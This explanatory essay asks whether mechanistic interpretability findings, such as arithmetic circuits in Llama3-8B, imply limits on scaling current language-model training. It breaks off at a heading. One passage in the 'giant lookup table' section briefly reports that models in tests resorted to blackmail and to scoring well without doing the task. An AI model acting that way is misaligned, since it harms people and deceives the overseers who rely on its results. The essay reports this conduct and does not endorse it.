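# Whether mechanistic interpretability findings bound what scaling the current training paradigm can achieve

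## How language models are trained and how their circuits are studied

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Today it mainly studies large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose the training procedure and data for these models, but nobody writes the resulting program by hand, and people can't tell how it works just by reading the billions of numbers in a finished model. Interpretability researchers try to recover the computation from those numbers.

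Circuit studies suggest that language models do arithmetic with many small rules, where a schoolchild would use one procedure. Some writers infer from this that training ever larger models in the present way must run into a limit. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what training rewards and on how much a reported "circuit" establishes.

### One prompt through a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how models do arithmetic, using prompts such as "226 – 68 =", which is short enough to follow from start to finish. The model in this example is Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

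A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so the prompt becomes four tokens. A table called the embedding matrix holds a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers. The network then passes four vectors, one for each position in the prompt, through 32 layers.

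Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is the output of the layer's attention part and f the output of its feed-forward part. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Since every component only adds to it, the final vector is a sum of contributions from all the components below, and one can ask how much each of them put in. For Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this additive structure is one of the things that make transformers comparatively easy to analyse.

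Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel (32 in Llama3-8B). Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, after one more matrix multiplication. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token when computing its output at the "=" position copies information about 226 to that position, where the model has to produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that very few heads matter for sums, and that each of them copies information from a single number or operator to the last position.

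The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers (14,336 in Llama3-8B), applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long list are the neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its response. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds favours the tokens for numbers in that range.

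After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at "=" by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. "158" gets the highest probability. A single run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one next token. To generate longer text, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again.

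### The stages of training

Training starts from random parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives text and predicts probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. After each attempt, an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and this process repeats trillions of times. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares training to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

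The training objective does not specify a method for predicting text. A lookup table, a loose collection of rules and a textbook algorithm all have the same loss if they assign the same probabilities to the training text. Researchers have to study the trained network to find out which one it learned.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as example conversations with good answers. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on people's preferences between answers.

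A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding problems with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, the program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable and the failed ones less probable. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. RLVR rewards correct answers, whereas pretraining rewards closely matching text that people have already written.

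Models trained with RLVR tend to write long chains of thought, which are reasoning tokens that the model reads back as input. In the running example, the model might write 226 − 60 = 166 and then 166 − 8 = 158. Each token requires a forward pass, but later passes can then use the intermediate result 166 from the input. The surrounding software may also give the model tools. When the model writes a command in a set format, a program executes it and adds the result to the input. With a calculator, a model can multiply two twenty-digit numbers without any internal mechanism for doing so.

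"Current training paradigm" here means transformers that developers pretrain to predict the next token, then fine-tune and train by reinforcement learning, and run with long written reasoning and tools. People disagree about what the paradigm includes, and some of the disagreement about its limits is about this definition.

The case for making models larger rests largely on scaling laws, curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is

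L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The last two terms fall as powers of model size and data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, roughly the unpredictability of text. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to N times D, so if N and D rise in balance, the loss above E also falls as a power of compute.

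With an exponent of 0.3, close to values that researchers have fitted for language models, ten times as much data halves the data term, and the next halving takes ten times as much again. The curve therefore keeps falling, but each further gain requires more data than the last. L is an average over every token in a body of text, and the formula has no term for subtraction or any other single task, or for the mechanism behind an improvement. Loss can fall smoothly whether a network is learning general procedures or accumulating special cases, which is why people on both sides of the argument study networks' internal workings.

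### Finding a circuit

Parameters stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input, such as the output of a neuron or the contents of the residual stream. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something, such as "even number". A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts may be attention heads, whole MLP layers, single neurons or features, depending on how finely the researcher divides the network.

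Rai and colleagues illustrate the idea with an induction circuit, which earlier researchers found in a toy model. When a text begins "Mr Dursley was thin and bold" and later reaches "Mr D" again, the circuit continues with "urs". It needs only two heads. The first, in an earlier layer, records at each position which token came just before. At the second "D", the other head uses this record to find the position right after the first "D" and raises the probability of the token there. The procedure does not depend on the particular tokens, so it can complete a name that never occurred in training.

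For sums, Nikankin and colleagues had to search. They took 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations, all of which the model already answered correctly, and used activation patching. In a patching experiment one runs the model on a second prompt, say "21 + 17 =", and stores its activations. Then one runs "226 – 68 =" and replaces the activation of a single component with the stored one. If the component matters, the output should shift from 158 towards 38. The measure of the shift was

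effect = ½ × [ (P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158) ]

with P the probability before the replacement and P′ the probability after it. Patching can show that a component carries information on which the answer depends. In Llama3-8B the MLP layers had larger effects than the attention heads. The first MLP mattered at the positions of the numbers and the operator, and the middle and late ones at the final position.

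Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher disables a component, by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, to test whether the behaviour depends on that component under the conditions of the test. An average is often the better choice because it removes only what is specific to the current prompt. For example, the mean activation over many arithmetic prompts still carries the information that the prompt involves arithmetic.

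A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations at one place in a network, without changing the network itself. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes at every layer and position to pick out the correct answer from 1,000 candidates, and got high accuracy only at the final position, from layer 16 on. A successful probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it, so researchers often combine probing with patching.

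Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they need to know how much of the behaviour it accounts for. The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. For a circuit c in a model M, Nikankin and colleagues define it as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 whenever the model answers correctly. NL(c) is its value when every component outside the circuit has its average activation, and NL(∅) its value when all components do. If the fully averaged network scored 0.5 and the circuit alone 0.98, faithfulness would be 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96. (These inputs are invented, but 0.96 is the average that the study reports for its arithmetic circuits.)

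This high figure means that the parts in the circuit are nearly enough by themselves on sums the model gets right. It does not show what procedure those parts carry out. Because the sample included no failed sums, it also gives no direct evidence about why the model fails.

### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Interference between overlapping features stays small if few are active at once. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and neurons with several meanings can also arise without it.

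If superposition is right, the sensible thing is to look for the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that does this. Its first half turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and its second half rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises having much active in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z then corresponds to one direction in a learned dictionary, and people (or other models) label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. Such a dictionary can show what a network may be representing. Whether the network computes with those units takes a separate intervention to settle.

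Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used dictionaries of this kind to build attribution graphs. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features read from one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. On a small 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original about half the time on a test that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention weights fixed. The resulting model reproduces the original output exactly, and the researchers can trace how much each feature contributed to the others.

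In the researchers' worked example, the model completes an invented acronym by writing "DAG" after "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The attribution graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune them, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. An attribution graph can show a plausible chain of intermediate steps for one token of one prompt, but not why the model attended to particular earlier tokens. Researchers then test the chain by boosting or suppressing features in the original model.

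### The field in late 2026

As of late 2026, the field has many methods but no agreed standard for judging their findings. Barez and colleagues, who survey work up to the middle of the year, describe mechanistic explanations as often incomplete and resource-intensive to scale. Most circuit methods still explain one token at a time, and behaviour that unfolds over a long output is hard to trace. The survey treats these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. Researchers also disagree about the goal. Some still want complete reverse-engineering, while the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that now prefers to test its tools on proxy tasks relevant to the safety of current models. Superposition is also in dispute again. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped to propose it, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *I Can See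 Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which found that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. If that holds up, circuits will be much easier to read, though a neuron with one clear job may still implement a very narrow rule. The blogger considers the work important but the excitement overdone, and *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful essay on the same claim, still describes interpretability as "very far from being solved".

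## The argument from circuits to a limit on scaling

Many of the circuits that researchers have read in detail do something narrow, like the neuron in Llama3-8B that promotes answers between 150 and 180. Writers who expect scaling to run into a limit start from findings of this kind. They seldom spell out every step, but the argument needs four premises:

1. The circuits found so far are shallow heuristics, simple local rules that are right on some inputs and silent or wrong on others.
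2. These circuits are typical of the whole model.
3. More training of the same kind produces more circuits of the same kind.
4. Such circuits, however many there are and however they are chained, cannot deliver some capability X.

If all four hold, X needs a different paradigm.

The evidence for shallow heuristics comes mainly from arithmetic and from small networks trained on Othello, which seem to work out the state of the board with many local rules. But "shallow heuristic" combines two separate properties. A circuit is shallow if it takes few sequential steps, and it is a heuristic if it works on only some inputs. The induction circuit that completes "Mr D" with "urs" is very shallow, with two heads, yet it works on names that never occurred in training.

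It is also hard to tell whether the known circuits are typical. Simple rules are easier to recognise than complicated data structures, so a search would mostly find simple rules even in a network that contained much else.

A plausible mechanism supports the premise about further training. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, holds that deep learning produces the "most shallow" capabilities that fit its data and keeps networks as close to lookup tables as possible. A half-built general procedure may not lower the loss at all, so training doesn't push it towards completion. An existing rule does lower the loss, and removing it to make room for something better reduces accuracy in the meantime. Some people contrast this with evolution, which tries random changes and selects over whole lifetimes, so every situation in which an adaptation helps counts in its favour. But evolution has also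 mostly produced rather narrow intelligence, with humans as the exception, and these arguments can't replace examining what larger networks learn.

Most of the dispute is about the last premise, which links mechanism to capability. As worded, it is very strong. A logic gate is a simpler rule than anything in the literature on circuits, yet engineers build whole computers from logic gates. To be believable, the premise needs to specify what X is and include a claim about how many circuits a network can hold, how deep they can go, or how well training can connect them.

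### What "limit" can mean

Suppose a language model cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single forward pass. This failure could have three different explanations, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

Perhaps no setting of the weights in that network could compute the product, which would be a limit of expressivity. Establishing such a limit takes a mathematical proof about the architecture and requires no training. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish evidence from the properties of untrained models, such as architecture and training objective, from evidence about trained ones. They point out that complexity theory gives provable bounds on what transformers can compute, though changing the architecture or how people run the model can lift some of these bounds. A circuit in a trained model is the wrong evidence for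 a limit of expressivity because it belongs to one setting of the weights, and the claim is about all of them.

Another possibility is that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. This is a limit of learning, and circuits are relevant evidence here because they show what training found. A convincing argument would still need more than a single model. It might start with hand-constructed weights for the task, then show that training runs of many sizes keep settling on something worse. If a different mix of data fixes the problem, the limit came from the data.

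The limit could instead be one of efficiency, where training would find the weights, but only with more data or computing power than anyone can get. Evidence for such a limit is a curve showing how slowly loss falls as resources are added. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to their depth. The paper attributes this to layers that do much the same job and average out one another's errors, rather than each building on the last. The abstract calls this regime inefficient but robust, and suggests that better efficiency may require new architectures. This is real support for a limit of efficiency, but the paper gives no task that a deep enough network of the present kind could never do.

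Some people who expect a plateau mean this kind of limit. They accept that an extremely wide network might cure cancer, but think training it would cost so much that another architecture would get there first. This is a weaker claim than saying that scaling cannot achieve such a result, because the limit moves whenever chips get cheaper or data gets better. Even so, the two claims may have the same practical implications for a company deciding what to build next.

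### A giant lookup table of circuits

The fullest version of the argument is the "GLUT-of-circuits" view, which dates from early 2026 (GLUT is short for giant lookup table). It began as an attempt to explain why the AI systems of 2026 are usually not ruthless optimisers. In 2019, its originator would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals tirelessly and exploit every loophole. The proposed explanation is that a system can be very capable without having much of an agent inside it.

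On this view, a language model is a large collection of circuits that works rather like a lookup table. Each circuit has limited depth. Circuits can use one another's outputs as inputs, and they tolerate small errors in their inputs. The network computes the circuits in superposition, so their number grows faster than the network's width.

The limit on depth comes from a back-of-envelope estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, whose vectors have 12,288 entries. Multiplying such a vector by a matrix means adding up 12,288 products for each entry of the result. If the additions run in parallel, in pairs, each step halves the number of terms, so the sum takes

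log₂(12,288) ≈ 13.6

or about 14 steps. Every layer chains several operations of this size, and with 96 layers a forward pass comes to some thousands of steps, however hard the problem is. Critics object that the estimate gives each circuit the whole weight matrix to itself at every layer. Circuits that share the weights would be a good deal shorter, and the network would have to do more by passing results from one circuit to the next.

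A lookup table needs a way to find the right entry. The view's originator infers that another shallow computation picks the circuits, using features of the problem that the network can detect in parallel. This is supposed to fit how models behave. They often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to work out a complicated new strategy. When models in tests have resorted to blackmail or found a way to score well without doing the task, the behaviour looked opportunistic, with no larger plan and little effort to hide it afterwards. These are impressions from watching models work, and a system that planned badly could leave much the same impression.

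There is also a guess that a trillion-parameter model would hold fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. *Circuits in Superposition* gives a mathematical construction for packing many small networks into a large one, and finds that the large network cannot hold more small networks than it has parameters. For a trillion-parameter model, that would be at most a trillion, a thousandth of the guessed limit. Real networks probably do not use this construction, as the post warns. We can also learn little from the count alone, because behaviour depends on how circuits combine, and a million circuits can form 10¹⁸ different chains of three.

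On this view, further training will bring some gains and then a plateau, or else models will get better at what is easy to measure and worse at what is hard to measure. Wildly superhuman capabilities would require a new paradigm, or at least an overhaul of parts of the present one. Models have kept improving since the view was proposed, but a predicted plateau is difficult to check without a date or a task. The view's originator admits to having no answer when asked which concrete capability a language model will lack in a given year.

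A larger doubt is that the estimate of depth applies to one forward pass, while a long chain of thought takes thousands. The originator suspects that passing results through single tokens is a serious bottleneck, but grants that long chains of thought may allow enough chaining to reach the capabilities in question, which would make the matter moot. The argument depends most on the premise that circuits cannot deliver X "however they are chained", and its fullest statement leaves that premise open.

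### Could heuristics be enough?

A rival position, the heuristics hypothesis, accepts the finding about circuits but rejects the conclusion. It holds that a neural network is only a bag of heuristics and needs nothing more. A heuristic is a simple, local, interpretable function that the network has learned from data, such as a lookup, a bit of arithmetic or a logical test. Each layer contains many, and their outputs feed the heuristics in later layers. Enough of them can approximate any function to any desired accuracy, so behaviour that looks like complex reasoning may come from parts that do no complex reasoning themselves. Its proponent expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with models getting very good at some things while staying bad at others.

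The bag-of-heuristics idea rules nothing out if the bag can be any size, because any computation would then qualify, as the proponent acknowledges. One critic suggested bounds that would make the idea testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five heuristics below it, or to receive and pass on no more than 30 bits. The proponent preferred to wait for more empirical work before committing to anything so specific. Without some bound of this sort, the pessimists' claim that heuristics cannot achieve X has no definite content either.

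An older experiment shows how imprecise the term can be. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a shift of 13 unusually well, which suggests memorised special cases, because that shift is the most common on the internet. But its accuracy also tended to be higher for small shifts than for large ones, as one would expect if it moved letters one step at a time and sometimes made mistakes. Some readers concluded that the model was reasoning, if noisily. Others replied that the model would show the same pattern if it had a set of rules for moving one letter forward and could combine them only a limited number of times, though both groups may well be describing the same mechanism.

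The most common reply to the argument for a limit is that people rely on heuristics too. Experienced firefighters, for example, mostly act on the first pattern that fits instead of comparing options. Human short-term memory is small, and few people train their quick judgments to do better than follow patterns that worked before. If human thought works this way and humans have a given capability, then heuristics can produce that capability.

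This is a good objection to the strong form of the premise, but it assumes that human thought consists entirely of heuristics. Defenders of a limit answer that people can also hold a sizeable state in mind while they search deliberately for a solution. Their opponents reply that a model with a chain of thought can search deliberately too. I think the difference in learning is harder to explain away. Much of what a person knows may be a patchwork of rules, but the process that acquires the rules is very general and runs all the time, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The human case therefore makes it likely that heuristics combined with some other ability can achieve a lot, but it doesn't show whether the current training paradigm supplies that ability, and it provides no evidence about capabilities that humans lack.

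### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case of a shallow mechanism, a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in a list. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of conversations that anyone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers listing all of those in which at least one side talks sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

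The machine can keep this up for an hour whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity for sensible behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. Block also allows that the machine might count as intelligent if people turned out to work in the same way.

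That dispute is about what deserves to be called intelligence. On the question of limits to capability, the example shows that we can't infer from a shallow mechanism alone that a system will fail. The machine's mechanism is about as shallow as possible, yet by stipulation it has the whole capability.

The trouble is its size. Block takes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's talk. The list then needs

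(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. On the same assumptions a two-hour test needs 10³⁰⁰⁰. This did not bother Block, whose point about the concept of intelligence needs only a logically possible machine. For a forecast about real machines it decides the matter. A lookup table for open-ended conversation runs into a limit of efficiency, and we can work that out from the mechanism together with a count of the cases it has to cover.

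Block also considers ways to save memory. The programmers could store conversations as a branching tree, so that those with the same opening share it. They could also settle for a machine that does only as well as most people, and combine a fairly small number of trees with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father" and turning the user's remarks into questions. Such tricks only postpone the explosion, but Block adds that human minds may also only postpone it, for long enough to get by. Whether a large stock of heuristics postpones it long enough for some capability is then a question of quantity, which inspecting a few of them won't answer.

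Language models are not literally machines of this type. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that is not in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that the models interpolate, meaning they do well on inputs sufficiently similar to their training examples and are unreliable on others. This is a claim about behaviour, which researchers can test by giving the models unfamiliar problems.

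Block's list needs a separate entry for every conversation, but if circuits can combine, a thousand of them in chains of ten allow up to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, different sequences. Most of those sequences would be useless, and training has to make the useful ones work. Still, the inference from a lookup table to a limit on scaling is safe only for a system that stores its cases one by one. Applying it to circuits requires showing that they fail to combine.

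### *Perceptrons* and deeper networks

There is a famous case in which researchers did derive a limit from a mechanism, and it happens to concern neural networks. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, analysed machines that reach a decision by adding up evidence from many small tests, which makes them a fair ancestor of the bag of heuristics. Such a machine looks at a figure X, say a black shape on a white grid, and computes

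ψ(X) = 1 if α₁φ₁(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each φ is a test that outputs 1 or 0, each α is the weight of that test, and θ is a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the tests.

Some properties of a shape can be checked with small tests. A figure fails to be convex only if it has two points with a gap on the straight line between them, so a machine can check convexity by looking at three points at a time. But Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron can decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, if each of its tests covers only a region of limited diameter.

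The proof uses four long figures that share the same middle part and differ only at their ends. The original figure is in separate pieces. Changing its left end connects it, and so does changing its right end, but changing both leaves it in pieces again. Let s be the weighted sum for the original figure, minus the threshold. Because the figure is disconnected, s ≤ 0. Changing the left end adds some amount a to the sum, and changing the right end adds b. The perceptron has to accept both of these figures, so

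s + a > 0 and s + b > 0.

If the figures are long enough, no single test covers both ends, so changing both ends adds exactly a + b to s. Since s ≤ 0 and s + b > 0, b is positive. Then s + a + b is larger than s + a, which is already above zero, so the perceptron accepts a figure that is in pieces.

This argument does not depend on the training data, the number of tests or the choice of weights, so the limit is strictly one of expressivity. Tests that can look at scattered points are also limited. In a walk-through of the book's theorems, Liu shows that the number of points a single test must examine grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of cells in the grid. To compute parity, which is whether the number of black cells is odd, at least one test has to look at every cell.

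Minsky and Papert kept this separate from more practical problems. A perceptron may be able to compute something in principle but need weights of vastly different sizes. Under Liu's bound for parity, a reliable perceptron on a grid of only 10 by 10 cells needs a weight of at least 2⁹⁹, about 6 × 10²⁹. Learning may also take too long. A convergence theorem guarantees that training will eventually find correct weights if they exist, so learning adds no further limit in principle. But for some tasks the time required grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid, which makes the guarantee of little practical use.

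The book also describes a small robot that can determine whether a figure is connected by moving about the grid one step at a time and storing just two positions. On a grid of a million cells, two positions take about 40 bits. A single round of voting by local tests cannot determine connectedness, but a machine can do it easily if each step can depend on the last.

All these theorems concern networks with one layer of adjustable weights, whereas today's language models descend from networks with many. On many-layered networks, *Perceptrons* offers only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension is "sterile", and calls it an important research problem to explain or reject that judgment. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that *Perceptrons* had demonstrated "something much less than this", and conceded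 that it was misleading to suggest that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. By then a small network with more than one layer had learned exclusive-or (parity for two inputs), which no one-layer network can compute, after 2,232 rounds of training. Papert thought it reasonable to find this either impressive or feeble.

The theorems still hold, but the intuition was wrong, even though Minsky and Papert knew these machines extremely well. Papert recalls that they sometimes took years to prove a conjecture about perceptrons or to discover that it was seriously flawed.

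So far, the argument from circuits is closer to an intuition than to a theorem. Minsky and Papert could specify which tests a perceptron was allowed and prove that a particular task, deciding whether a figure is connected, was out of reach. There is no agreed limit on what counts as a "shallow heuristic", and the task said to be out of reach is often just "wildly superhuman" performance. To get a result as firm as theirs, someone would have to fix the depth of the circuits and the number of passes a model may chain together, then prove that a named task cannot be done within those limits. A proof about one forward pass would not cover chains of thought or tool use. If the claim is instead that suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them, a proof about what networks can express will not help, and the evidence has to come from trained networks.

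## Heuristics and algorithms: how models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of the premise that known circuits are shallow heuristics, because the general algorithm is familiar. A child who has learned column addition can add numbers of any length using a table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four pretrained models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) with no extra training on arithmetic. Their prompts combined two numbers between 0 and 300 and had single-token answers. The circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 still contained whole MLP layers, so they then patched individual neurons. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Across the 16 middle and late layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations.

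Plots of these neurons' activity showed recognisable patterns. Some neurons respond when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain range. Others respond to numbers with a certain remainder, such as even numbers, or a certain digit pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. A few respond when both numbers are equal. A program then compared every neuron with every rule of these kinds, and 91% of the top neurons matched at least one. The standard was fairly lenient, because a match needed only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron most and those the rule predicted, and the program had a great many ranges and remainders to try.

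The ablations are better evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where that heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. The researchers also predicted from each prompt alone which heuristics should apply to it. Disabling neurons associated with those heuristics lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons associated with other heuristics.

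In Pythia-6.9B, which has public training checkpoints, the heuristics built up gradually from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a competing mechanism. The gradual buildup differs from "grokking", in which small networks trained only on modular addition switch rather suddenly to a general method.

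Nikankin and colleagues conclude that better mathematical ability "may require fundamental changes to training and architectures". They are contrasting such changes with activation steering, a way of adjusting a finished model while it runs, not with scaling. They did not test whether more data or larger models would eventually produce something better. They suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies learned early, and leave open whether regularisation, a standard way to discourage overfitting, would help. They also warn that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

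### 226 − 68, neuron by neuron

In the running example "226 – 68 =", the first MLP layer adds information about each number to its vector. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads in layers 16, 15 and 2 then copy the first number, the second number and the operator to the "=" position.

The heuristic neurons act next. Some depend on only one of the numbers, for example on whether 226 is even, and mostly produce information that later neurons use. Others depend on both numbers and directly raise the scores of possible answers. For example, the neuron for answers from 150 to 180 raises the scores of all 31 numbers in that range at once.

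A few such rules can single out one answer. Suppose a second neuron raises the score of every answer that ends in 8, and a third raises the score of every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. (The study found neurons of both kinds, but this combination is invented.) Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. If each rule adds one point, 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two, so the model can arrive at 158 without any single neuron computing 226 − 68.

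The model's errors seem to come less from missing rules than from rules that respond unreliably or too weakly. In a sample of 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but the total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

### Addition by rotation

Two of the same models look quite different in another study. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers began with how a network represents a number, and found that the vector for a number a is close to

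C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry grows steadily with a, while each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle once every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

The circle with period 10 works like a clock face with ten marks, 36° apart. The number 3 is at 108° and the number 4 is at 144°. Adding the angles gives 252°, which is the mark for 7. For 8 + 7, the angles 288° and 252° add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the mark for 5. Adding the angles therefore gives the last digit of 15 without a rule for carrying.

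A network stores coordinates, though, not angles. To add angles it could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 3 + 4 this gives (−0.31)(−0.81) − (0.95)(0.59) = 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31, which is the cosine of 252°. The mark for 3 has the same cosine, so the network also needs the sine to identify 7. A similar identity gives the sine as −0.95.

A single clock with 100 marks could in principle represent every number below 100, but its marks are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94. The shorter periods prevent such errors. The table shows how closely the angles of some candidate answers match those of the true sum, 95, where 1 means the same angle and −1 means the opposite angle.

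| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | 0.95 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |

With equal weights, the clocks rule out 94 easily but 85 only narrowly. The vector's steadily growing entry can help distinguish 85 from 95, and so would a clock with period 20, on which the two numbers are opposite each other. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the arrangement to people's preference for decimal digits over a slide rule.

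In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. Replacing a number's real activations with the fitted helix preserved most of the information the model needed for the sum. Formulas for the individual neurons, built from the same periods, recovered roughly 75% of the real neurons' performance.

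The researchers could not find the step in which the network multiplies sines and cosines, so its use of the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods. They still conclude that models trained on general text learn "complex mathematical algorithms", which is nearly the opposite of the neuron study's conclusion.

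### The graph for 36 + 59

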